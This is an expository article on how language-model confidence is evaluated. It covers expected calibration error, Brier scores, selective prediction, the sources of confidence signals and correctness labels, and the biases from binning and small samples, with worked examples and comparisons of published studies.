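# Expected calibration error, Brier scores and selective prediction as measures of language model uncertainty

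## Confidence, correctness and calibration

A language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. One remedy is to give each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the answer is correct. Anyone who can check the answers can also test the confidences, much as someone with a rain gauge can check a forecaster who announced a 70% chance of rain.

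Researchers mostly run this test in three ways. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each confidence and the outcome. In selective prediction, a system declines the questions on which its confidence is low, and the tester counts the errors among the rest. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard measures need only a confidence and a correctness label for each answer. The label is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The share of 1s is the base rate, which equals the model's accuracy when it answers every question.

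### Two models that are both right 90% of the time

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 900 right. The first assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every answer. The second assigns 0.98 to 900 of its answers, of which 882 are right, and 0.18 to the other 100, of which 18 are right. A reader with time to check 100 of the second model's answers would check those at 0.18 and find 82 of its 100 errors. The first model gives every answer the same confidence, so the reader would have to pick 100 at random and would find about ten errors.

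Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use a similar pair of models, without the numbers, to argue that users cannot tell from accuracy alone which outputs to trust. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. By that definition both models above are perfectly calibrated, since 0.9 matches 900 out of 1,000, 0.98 matches 882 out of 900 and 0.18 matches 18 out of 100. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give a similar example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. One of the models above is more useful than the other because of its ranking, meaning how well its confidence places right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense name calibration as the property that separates their two models, which is not quite right for the pair above.

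*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines perfect calibration as P(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the confidence and Z is the correctness label. This means that among answers with the same confidence, the proportion that are right equals that confidence. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guesswork gives 0.5. A constant confidence gives exactly 0.5 because every pair is tied.

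Giving every answer a confidence equal to the base rate, the share of answers that are correct, produces perfect calibration without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of language models in African languages, gives the example of a confidence of 30% on every item. If the model is right about 30% of the time, the calibration error is close to zero, but the confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

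Confidence scores can also rank answers perfectly while being poorly calibrated. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both failures with two answers, one wrong and one right. If both have a confidence of 0.5, the scores are calibrated but don't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. If the wrong answer has 0.9 and the right one 0.99, the ranking is perfect, but average confidence is nearly 95% while accuracy is 50%. This overconfidence doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which answer to check first, but it badly misleads someone who must decide whether an answer at 0.9 is safe to act on.

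Measurements of real models also show the gap between the two properties. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of confidence: what the model states, how far its behaviour shows a consensus on an answer, and a signal from inside the network. Their expected calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to separate statistically, so calibration error alone gave little reason to prefer any of the three. But the consensus signal had more than double the resolution of the stated confidence, where resolution is the extent to which the success rate differs from one confidence level to another. The comparison is imperfect because the pooled calibration errors rest on a different set of questions for each signal.

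### Calibration belongs to a collection of answers

Calibration describes a set of answers, so a single answer is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. A calibrated model should be wrong three times in ten when it gives a confidence of 0.7, so one wrong answer at that confidence is no evidence of a fault. A single case can refute only a confidence of exactly 0 or 1, and a reported 0 or 1 may have been rounded. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that return a decision together with a confidence, examined 728 answers in Portuguese with a confidence of 1.00 and found four wrong. Literal certainty allows no errors, but at two decimals 1.00 covers everything from 0.995 upwards, which is compatible with 724 right answers out of 728. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 98.60% to 99.85%.

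Calibration can only be measured over many answers, and the result depends on which answers are included. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.7 on each of a hundred questions, fifty easy and fifty hard, and gets 45 of the easy ones and 25 of the hard ones right. It is underconfident by 20 percentage points on the easy questions and overconfident by the same amount on the hard ones. These errors cancel over the full set, where the model is right 70% of the time and therefore perfectly calibrated.

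*Confidence Is Not a Promise* found something similar in practice. One model's expected calibration error in Portuguese was 0.045 over all requests, but 0.312 over requests about dates and times. Part of that difference is an artefact, because estimates of calibration error tend to be too high in small groups. The audit does not attribute the whole difference to this bias, which seems unlikely to produce a sevenfold difference on its own.

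A claim that a model is well calibrated is incomplete without the set of questions it was tested on. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) explain calibration with the example of a program that reads retinal scans. If the program is well calibrated, eight in ten of the scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease should show disease. They warn that good calibration in the laboratory does not guarantee good calibration on data that differ meaningfully from the training data. Scans from a hospital with different equipment may differ enough to make the program poorly calibrated.

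A small example that can be scored by hand helps show how the measures work. Suppose a model answers ten questions as follows.

| Answer | Confidence | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 |

Five of the ten answers are right, so the base rate is 0.5. The ranking is decent but imperfect because answer 4, which is wrong, ranks above answers 5 and 6, which are right. Ten answers are far too few to establish how well calibrated any real model is, but they are enough to show how each measure is calculated. Every measure can take the same two columns as input, so the results are comparable.

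### Two sources of uncertainty

A model can have a confidence of 0.5 for different reasons. No amount of learning can raise its confidence above 0.5 on the toss of a fair coin, an example from the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). The model may also have a confidence of 0.5 about the birthplace of a minor poet, but it could find the answer in a reference book. Statisticians call uncertainty that more knowledge would remove *epistemic*, and uncertainty that lies in the question itself *aleatoric*. In language models, aleatoric uncertainty often has more to do with wording than with chance. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes a model that knows the answer but still produces several different valid responses, because the question is ambiguous or the answer can be phrased correctly in many ways.

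The standard scores do not separate uncertainty due to an ambiguous question from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, illustrate this with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone will need a cast. Suppose the model gives a 50% probability to a large group of scans. Every scan may be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which is which. In either case half of the patients end up in a cast, so the 50% is calibrated, and one label per scan cannot distinguish the cases. A second, independent doctor's opinion on each scan would distinguish them, because the two doctors would disagree about half the time on truly ambiguous scans and never on clear ones. A benchmark with one correctness label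 per question lacks the second label needed to do this.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters in practice, though people disagree about how far to rely on it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and searching documents or training further when it is epistemic. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, doubt that the distinction stays fixed long enough to act on. In a conversation, the uncertainty from an ambiguous question looks irreducible only until the system asks the user what they meant, which would often be better than abstaining.

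Kirchhof and colleagues also find that the textbook definitions contradict one another in very simple cases. For example, an observer might know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. The observer has as much epistemic uncertainty as possible if it is defined as disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but almost none if it is defined as the number of hypotheses remaining. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty survives any amount of further data of the usual kind but disappears after a single observation of another kind, so whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which observations are allowed.

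Scoring does not require settling most of this dispute. Expected calibration error and the Brier score use only a confidence and a label, so they treat a 0.5 on the coin the same as a 0.5 on the poet.

### From rain forecasts to language models

The problem of scoring stated probabilities comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wrote that forecasters who knew how their superiors would grade them could "hedge" by announcing whatever would earn the best grade instead of what they expected. He wanted a scheme that "cannot influence the forecaster in any undesirable way", and proposed what is now called the Brier score.

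His worked example also has ten cases, each a forecast of rain or no rain. It rained in three of them. A forecaster who could not tell one case from another would have done best to forecast a 0.3 probability of rain every time.

Brier also tabulated 85 forecasts against their outcomes. When the forecast probability of rain was 0.80 or more, it rained only half the time, so the forecaster was overconfident at the top of the scale. He also saw that matching observed frequencies is not enough, because a forecaster who only gives probabilities near the middle of the scale can be well calibrated but of little help. The most useful forecasts, he wrote, are generally those near 0 or 1. By 1988, when *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* was published, the Brier score was one of the most widely used scores for rain probabilities, and the US National Weather Service used a slightly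 modified version.

Selective prediction has a separate origin, in machines that read printed characters. The collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints the two founding papers, both by the engineer C. K. Chow. In 1957 Chow considered machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents, and allowed them to reject a character instead of identifying it. He assigned the largest penalty to a misreading, a smaller one to a rejection and the smallest to a correct reading, and from such penalties he derived the best possible decision rule.

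Chow's 1970 paper states that rule in its familiar form, which is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely character falls below a threshold. A rejected character goes to a second scan or a human inspector. The paper also points out that rejection prevents some errors but rejects some characters that would have been read correctly, and that the exchange is "seldom one for one".

Machine learning researchers took up both rejection and calibration. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey methods descended from Chow's rule and distinguish between rejecting a case because it is ambiguous and rejecting it because it is unlike anything in the training data. This distinction only roughly matches the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because ambiguity here includes cases where the model is too simple to capture the true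 pattern. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks made fewer classification errors but were worse calibrated, and that simple adjustments after training could correct much of the miscalibration.

These measures are now also used for language models, though developers do not always report them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included them. They present this as an illustration, not a complete survey.

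Part of the interest in these measures now comes from AI safety. One safety goal is a system that can "know what it doesn't know", a phrase Rudner and Toner adapt for machine learning. Calibration attracts safety researchers because they can measure this goal against checkable answers, without first agreeing on the values the system should serve. Stating what a system should aim at or respect, precisely enough to train or test it, is a separate and older problem called value specification.

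## Where the confidence and the correctness label come from

Because a language model only produces text, a tester has to choose how to get a confidence from that text, or from the computation behind it, and how to decide whether the answer was right. Both choices add errors, so the same model can look well or badly calibrated depending on the methods the tester chose.

### Token and sequence probabilities

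A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product of these:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here T is the number of tokens. Almost every factor is below 1, so long answers get tiny values. If each token has probability 0.9, an answer of five tokens gets 0.59 and an answer of fifty gets 0.005. The usual fix is length normalization, which takes the T-th root, p(y | x)^(1/T). This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it equals 0.9 for both answers.

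This signal requires no extra computation, but the tester needs the token probabilities, which not every provider supplies. For that reason, Tao, Dong and colleagues had to leave it out for DeepSeek's models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025).

Taking the root makes answers of different lengths comparable, but the result measures how predictable the wording was, not how likely the answer is to be right. A model that is 90% sure of Paris may divide that 90% among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so that each phrasing gets a low probability. The measure also gives "the" as much weight as the word that carries the answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives this as a reason why token probabilities are often miscalibrated in free-form answers.

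Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this, because the tester can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D. The tester still has to decide whether to divide each probability by the total for the four letters. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, put an average of 24% of their probability on the four letters, against 99% for instruction-tuned models. Without the division, a base model's confidence mostly reflects whether it picked up the answer format. Instruction-tuned models have a different problem, since the tuning tends to push nearly all the probability onto one letter. Even after the division, the letter probabilities were far less well calibrated on questions that required reasoning than on factual ones.

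A higher answer probability can even predict a wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3, a family of open-weight models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability predicted a wrong answer when reasoning was on but a right one when it was off. The weights were identical in both modes, yet a tester who had checked the signal in one would have been misled in the other.

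Another method shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and uses the probability of "(A)" as the confidence. This measure, called P(True), also requires access to token probabilities, plus a second query, but it concerns whether the answer is true rather than how it is worded. Müller and colleagues found that several models gave nearly every answer a P(True) close to 1, with no meaningful relation to correctness. They suggest that a model that has just written out one line of reasoning is already committed to its conclusion. That would fit the better results on short factual questions in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), where P(True) ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the four other signals tested.

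### Stated numbers and hedging

Verbalized confidence is a number that the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Anyone who can read the output can collect it, even if the model's internals are closed. But models tend to repeat the same few high numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that the number reflects both whether the model's internal state registers uncertainty and whether its words express that uncertainty accurately. A tester can't tell from a bad score which of these went wrong.

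People more often express doubt by hedging, and a second model can convert hedges into numbers. Tao and colleagues used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as this judge. Their instructions to it include worked examples about an episode of a television series. A reply beginning "I think" gets 0.8, a reply that wavers between two episodes gets 0.5, and a reply that doesn't answer gets 0. This method also needs only the text and the second model. They checked the judge by giving it sentences containing phrases from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain", and its numbers rose in the expected order. This shows that the judge can order hedges, but not that answers containing "probably" are right as often as its number implies.

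The judge's score can also reflect something other than hedging. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, answered 25% of questions correctly, yet its hedging score had an AUROC of 0.763, higher than the 0.705 of the 32-billion-parameter version. Tao and colleagues attribute such results to replies that did not follow the instructions. The judge gave these replies low confidence and most of them were wrong, so the score separated right answers from wrong ones even though the small model had expressed no doubt.

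### Agreement among repeated samples

A tester can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. For sample i out of n, Müller and colleagues define the confidence as

cᵢ = (number of other samples that give the same answer as i) / (n − 1)

If seven of ten samples say Paris, each of the seven gets 6/9, or 0.67. A lone Lyon gets 0.

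The counting requires a rule for when two answers are the same. For arithmetic, answers match if the numbers are equal. For free text, a common method is to ask another model whether each answer implies the other, and to group them if so. "Paris" and "It's Paris" then count as the same answer, so probability isn't split among phrasings.

Semantic entropy, a well-known related method, measures how spread out the samples are over all the same groups, while agreement uses only the share of one group. Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The agreement is roughly 0.6 and the entropy is 0.90. If they fall into groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the agreement is the same but the entropy rises to 1.23. Entropy uses more of the information, but it isn't a probability, so comparing it with a success rate requires converting it first. Müller and colleagues left out many published methods because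 their scores don't run from 0 to 1.

Agreement can be measured from the text alone, though it multiplies the computation by the number of samples. It has done well in most comparisons. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* tested three models on ten sets of free-form questions and found that agreement was the best signal that requires no training, although it was still overconfident. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) compared how well agreement and uncertainty measured inside a single response predicted when the majority answer would be wrong. Agreement scored about 0.78 and the single-response measures about 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also gives some reason to expect agreement to work, since it found that base models are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers even though they are trained only to predict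 the next token.

Agreement among samples is a poor measure of confidence when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when the model's default answer is wrong and all fifteen samples match it in meaning, so agreement is 100%. According to Althoubi's summary of those results, semantic entropy detected such errors slightly worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.46), compared with 0.88 for other errors.

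Reasoning seems to make agreement between samples worse at exposing errors. Althoubi switched Qwen3's reasoning on and off and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. With reasoning on, this probability was higher in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The rise also appeared in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that both modes got wrong, so it doesn't seem to come from the two modes failing on different problems. This matters less in practice because reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%.

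### Deciding whether an answer is right

Exact match is the simplest way to get a label. A program compares the option letter, number or string with a reference answer. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it marks a correct paraphrase wrong, and the program first has to find the answer in the reply. Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17% of responses because their search patterns could not extract an answer or a confidence. Some of those answers were correct, and replies that break the required format are unlikely to be a random sample of all replies.

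For code, the correctness label usually comes from unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. An overly strict test can also reject a program that does what was asked.

When answers vary in wording, testers increasingly use a judge model to compare each answer with the reference. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists some systematic errors that judges make, including sensitivity to the prompt and to an answer's position. Müller and colleagues checked their own labels by giving 10,000 responses to three different judges, which all agreed on 97.74% of them. This suggests that the choice of judge had little effect on the labels, but all three judges could still make the same mistake.

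Researchers check the other methods against human marking, which is slow. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven automatic methods with human marks, using four marks for each of 450 answers. Judge models agreed with people best. Most measures based on overlapping words or similar embeddings did poorly, partly because they produce a score and the tester must choose a cut-off for "correct". People also make mistakes, and experts dispute some of the reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions.

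### How a faulty label makes a calibrated model look overconfident

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and a judge recognizes 90% of right answers as right and 90% of wrong answers as wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, the model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. The judge marks 810 of those as right, along with 10 of the 100 wrong answers. The measured accuracy is therefore 82%, and the model appears overconfident by eight percentage points.

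| Confidence | Right answers per 1,000 | Answers the judge passes | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900 | 820 | 8 points overconfident |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | none |
| 0.2 | 200 | 260 | 6 points underconfident |

In general, if the true accuracy is a, the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) is s and its specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails) is t, then

measured accuracy = s·a + (1 − t)(1 − a)

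The pattern in the table depends on the judge rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones at the same rate. A strict string comparison might reject 15% of right answers and accept no wrong ones. Measured accuracy at 0.9 confidence would then be 76.5%, and the model would look overconfident at every level. Even a judge with equal error rates makes models look overconfident at high confidence, where most models place most of their answers.

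Someone who knows both rates can reverse the calculation and recover (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.9. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose a correction for this bias, with error margins that account for estimating the judge's reliability from a limited number of human marks. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying the same correction to two models can reverse their ranking if the judge is more reliable on one model's answers than on the other's, and gives an example from MMLU-Pro.

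Ranking measures are less affected by errors of this kind. Santilli and colleagues show that labelling errors unrelated to the confidence can pull AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour one confidence signal over another. The comparison becomes biased when the same factor distorts both the confidence and the label. For example, longer answers have lower sequence probabilities, and some word-overlap measures also give them lower scores. A correct but wordy answer then gets low confidence and a label of 0, so the confidence signal appears to have detected an error. In their tests, answer length alone was a competitive confidence signal under several such labels but came last when a judge model assigned the labels. They warn that a similar problem could arise if one model supplies both the confidence and the label.

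### Two large comparisons and their disagreement

Müller and colleagues ran one experiment on letter probabilities, with up to 20 open-weight models, and another on 685,000 long answers from 12 of those models. The questions for the second came from seven science and mathematics sets (eight if the easy and hard halves of one set count separately). They took 250 questions from each set and sampled ten responses to every prompt. For multiple choice, they asked about each of the four options in a separate prompt, so each of those sets produced 10,000 responses per model and each arithmetic set produced 2,500. "Long-form" refers to the reasoning, which averaged about 2,400 tokens on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and each response ended in a checkable answer.

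Agreement among samples was the only one of four signals that reliably tracked correctness. Stated confidence had no meaningful relation to accuracy in any instruction-tuned model. It tracked accuracy somewhat better in reasoning models, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss on the harder questions. Another signal, the product of token-level scores, fell towards zero as answers got longer.

Tao and colleagues were more favourable to models' own expressions of uncertainty. They tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 academic questions with up to ten options each. One prompt asked for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and hedged wording where the model was unsure, so that they could compare the stated score, the hedging and the token probabilities on the same reply. Averaged over all the models, hedging beat the other two by roughly 10% on calibration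 error and on AUROC, but results varied a good deal between models.

| Model | ECE, stated number | ECE, hedging | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Grok 3 beta | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.234 | 0.230 | 0.718 | 0.747 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.498 | 0.397 | 0.525 | 0.649 |

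For several of the strongest models, the stated number was at least as good as hedging. Hedging had its largest advantage on weak models, and part of that advantage probably comes from how the judge responded to badly formed replies.

The two studies disagree partly because they tested different signals. Müller and colleagues didn't test hedging, and Tao and colleagues left repeated sampling out of their main comparison. When Tao and colleagues did test repeated sampling, on Qwen3, agreement between the samples had the lowest calibration error at every model size (0.082 for the 32-billion-parameter model, against 0.218 for hedging), which is consistent with what Müller and colleagues found.

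The two studies do conflict over stated numbers, and the choice of models can't be the whole reason. Both tested Gemma 3 27B, for which Tao and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.718, well above chance. They asked for the number in the same reply as the answer, while Müller and colleagues asked afterwards. The tasks also differed, since one required picking from ten options and the other required judging a single option. The measure of success may matter most. Müller and colleagues relied largely on calibration plots, which group answers by confidence. When a model writes 90 or 95 nearly every time, the other groups hold few answers and their accuracy varies erratically. This can hide a modest tendency for correct answers to get higher confidence, which AUROC can still detect. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, and neither includes a model released in 2026.

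### Same question, different instructions

A meaningful statement of confidence shouldn't depend on whether the prompt asks for a "probability" or a "certainty". Xia and colleagues tested this on nine models and four sets of short factual questions. They changed only the instructions, using ten ways of asking for an answer and seven ways of asking for a confidence. The seven included scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 100% and 0 to 10, and a choice among phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

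Stated confidence varied the most. In one extreme case, GPT-4o's confidence in the same answer to a question about a children's television series ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on the request. P(True) ranged from 0.38 to 1.00 on the same question. The steadiest signals were those fitted to labelled answers in advance. One of these, a separate classifier trained to predict correctness, stayed between 0.28 and 0.32.

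A confidence score that doesn't depend on the answer would be steady, so Xia and colleagues also checked whether confidence changed when the answer's meaning did. On one biology question, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 0.90 for three versions of the correct answer, the ovary, and 0.95 for a wrong answer, the fallopian tube. Length-normalized token probability ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 for the correct versions and was 0.75 for the wrong answer. Only P(True) was higher for every correct version (1.00) than for the wrong answer (0.00), but it was among the signals most sensitive to the prompt.

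The standard measures can miss this kind of failure. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues built a confidence score that depended only on how hard each question was, not on the answer the model gave. Its calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83. Such a score would help someone decide which questions to hand to an expert, but it wouldn't help them choose between two different answers to the same question.

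### Essays and advice

All of these methods assume an answer that someone can mark right or wrong. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, an essay on the causes of the First World War has no single correct text whose probability a tester could look up, and any particular good essay is extremely improbable. Repeated sampling doesn't help much, because two essays can share a thesis and differ in everything else, and there is no obvious rule for deciding whether they are the same answer.

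One way to grade a long answer is to split it into claims and score each one. Müller and colleagues tried this on long scientific answers and got tens to hundreds of claims per answer, each needing its own check, though many were trivial or irrelevant. Checking every claim would still not detect omissions, since an essay can consist of forty true statements and omit an essential point. Another way is to write a marking scheme with a pass mark. The confidence is then the probability that this marker, using this scheme, will pass the essay. Even if that confidence is well calibrated, it may be a poor guide to whether the essay is good.

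Advice is even harder to label. Suppose a model recommends that someone leave their job, with a confidence of 0.8. The 0.8 could be the chance that they will be happier in a year, that they won't regret the decision, or that most careers advisers would agree. Each interpretation needs a different label. The label for the first takes a year to collect, and even then nobody will know how the year would have gone if the person had stayed. A tester could score some of the forecasts within the advice, such as the chance of finding new work within six months, but the recommendation itself has no correctness label until someone specifies what it was supposed to achieve.

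## Expected calibration error

Once every answer has a confidence and a correctness label, the most direct test of calibration is to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. With C for the confidence and Z for the label, as before, the definition of expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = E[ |P(Z = 1 | C) − C| ]

P(Z = 1 | C) is the proportion of right answers among those with confidence C. Expected calibration error is the absolute difference between that proportion and C, averaged over all the answers the model might give. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) traces the definition to a 1997 paper by Foster and Vohra.

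A finite test cannot reveal P(Z = 1 | C) exactly. If the confidences come from token probabilities, one answer may have a confidence of 0.8731 and no other answer may share it. The accuracy "at 0.8731" is then 0 or 1, depending on that one answer. Testers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages, using a formula that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* made standard:

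ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of answers in that bin that are right, and confₘ is the average confidence of all answers in the bin. The most common choice is 15 bins of equal width, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020).

### Scoring the ten answers

With ten equal bins, the ten-answer example fills three of them.

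| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.14, so confidence differs from accuracy by 14 percentage points on average.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) credits it to a 1977 paper by Murphy and Winkler. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The three points here all lie below it, so the model is overconfident at every level. ECE loses that information because it ignores the sign of each gap. However, the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*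 points out. The point at 0.2 looks as reliable as the others but is based on two answers.

Two variants use the same bins. RMS calibration error squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root:

√(0.4 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.20²) = √0.021 = 0.145

Roelofs and colleagues prefer RMS calibration error because it is more sensitive to very badly calibrated predictions, which tend to do more harm. It is never smaller than ECE on the same bins, so an RMS figure from one report and an ECE from another are not comparable. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, 0.20 in the example. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* suggests it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. But the largest gap is often in the smallest bin, as in this example, and chance affects that bin most.

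### Wide bins hide errors

If we change answer 7 from wrong to right, three of the four answers at 0.6 are right. The model is then underconfident by 0.15 at that level and still overconfident by 0.15 at 0.9. With ten bins, the ECE rises to 0.16. With two bins, split at 0.5, the eight answers at 0.6 and 0.9 share a bin. Their average confidence is 0.75 and six of the eight are right, so the gap is 0. Only the two answers at 0.2 still contribute, and the ECE falls to 0.04.

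By contrast, the original labels give an expected calibration error of 0.14 with ten bins, two bins or one, because the model is overconfident in every bin and no opposite errors cancel.

In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, putting different confidences in one bin can lower the measured error but never raise it. For any choice of bins, they constructed a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They then looked for the effect in an image classifier that was 64.3% accurate on ImageNet, a standard test. After adjusting its confidences by a common method, they measured its calibration on 25,000 images. Fifteen bins gave an RMS error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true figure was at least twice that.

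Roelofs and colleagues describe a variant that compares a bin's accuracy with each answer's confidence instead of the bin's average confidence. In the altered example, it gives the correct value, 0.16, even with two bins. But it also gives 0.16 for the original labels, where the correct value is 0.14, because it counts the ordinary spread of confidences within a wide bin as error.

Stated confidences are easier to bin than token probabilities. A model that only writes multiples of 0.05 has at most 21 confidence values, so a tester can give each value its own bin, and errors at different values can't cancel. A tester who uses ten equal bins instead has to check which bin includes each boundary value, because models tend to state round numbers such as 0.9, which fall on the boundaries. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* would put a confidence of exactly 0.9 in the lower bin, with any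 0.85s, while *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* would put it in the upper bin, with any 0.95s.

### Small samples create errors

Narrow bins avoid cancellation but hold fewer answers, and then chance alone produces gaps. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 0.5. Exactly five will be right only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise the accuracy differs from 0.5, and the formula counts the difference as calibration error. The expected gap is about 0.12 with 10 answers in the bin, 0.04 with 100 and 0.013 with 1,000. For a bin of n answers with true accuracy p, it is roughly

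√(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

so halving it takes four times as many answers. Gaps of this kind don't cancel between bins, because the formula drops their signs before averaging.

The ten-answer example is an extreme case. A perfectly calibrated system that gave the same ten confidences would have an average ECE of 0.19, so the observed 0.14 is no evidence that the system is miscalibrated.

Roelofs and colleagues measured this bias by simulation. They fitted curves to the outputs of real image classifiers, used them to generate artificial test results with a known calibration error, and compared that error with the estimates. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it hard to confirm that a model has become well calibrated. In a further simulation, reliably detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500, the error had to exceed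 10 points. Many language-model benchmarks have only a few hundred questions, so small differences in ECE on them are unreliable.

A correction exists for the squared version of the measure. Kumar and colleagues took it from meteorology, and it subtracts an estimate of the noise from each squared gap:

(accₘ − confₘ)² − accₘ(1 − accₘ) / (nₘ − 1)

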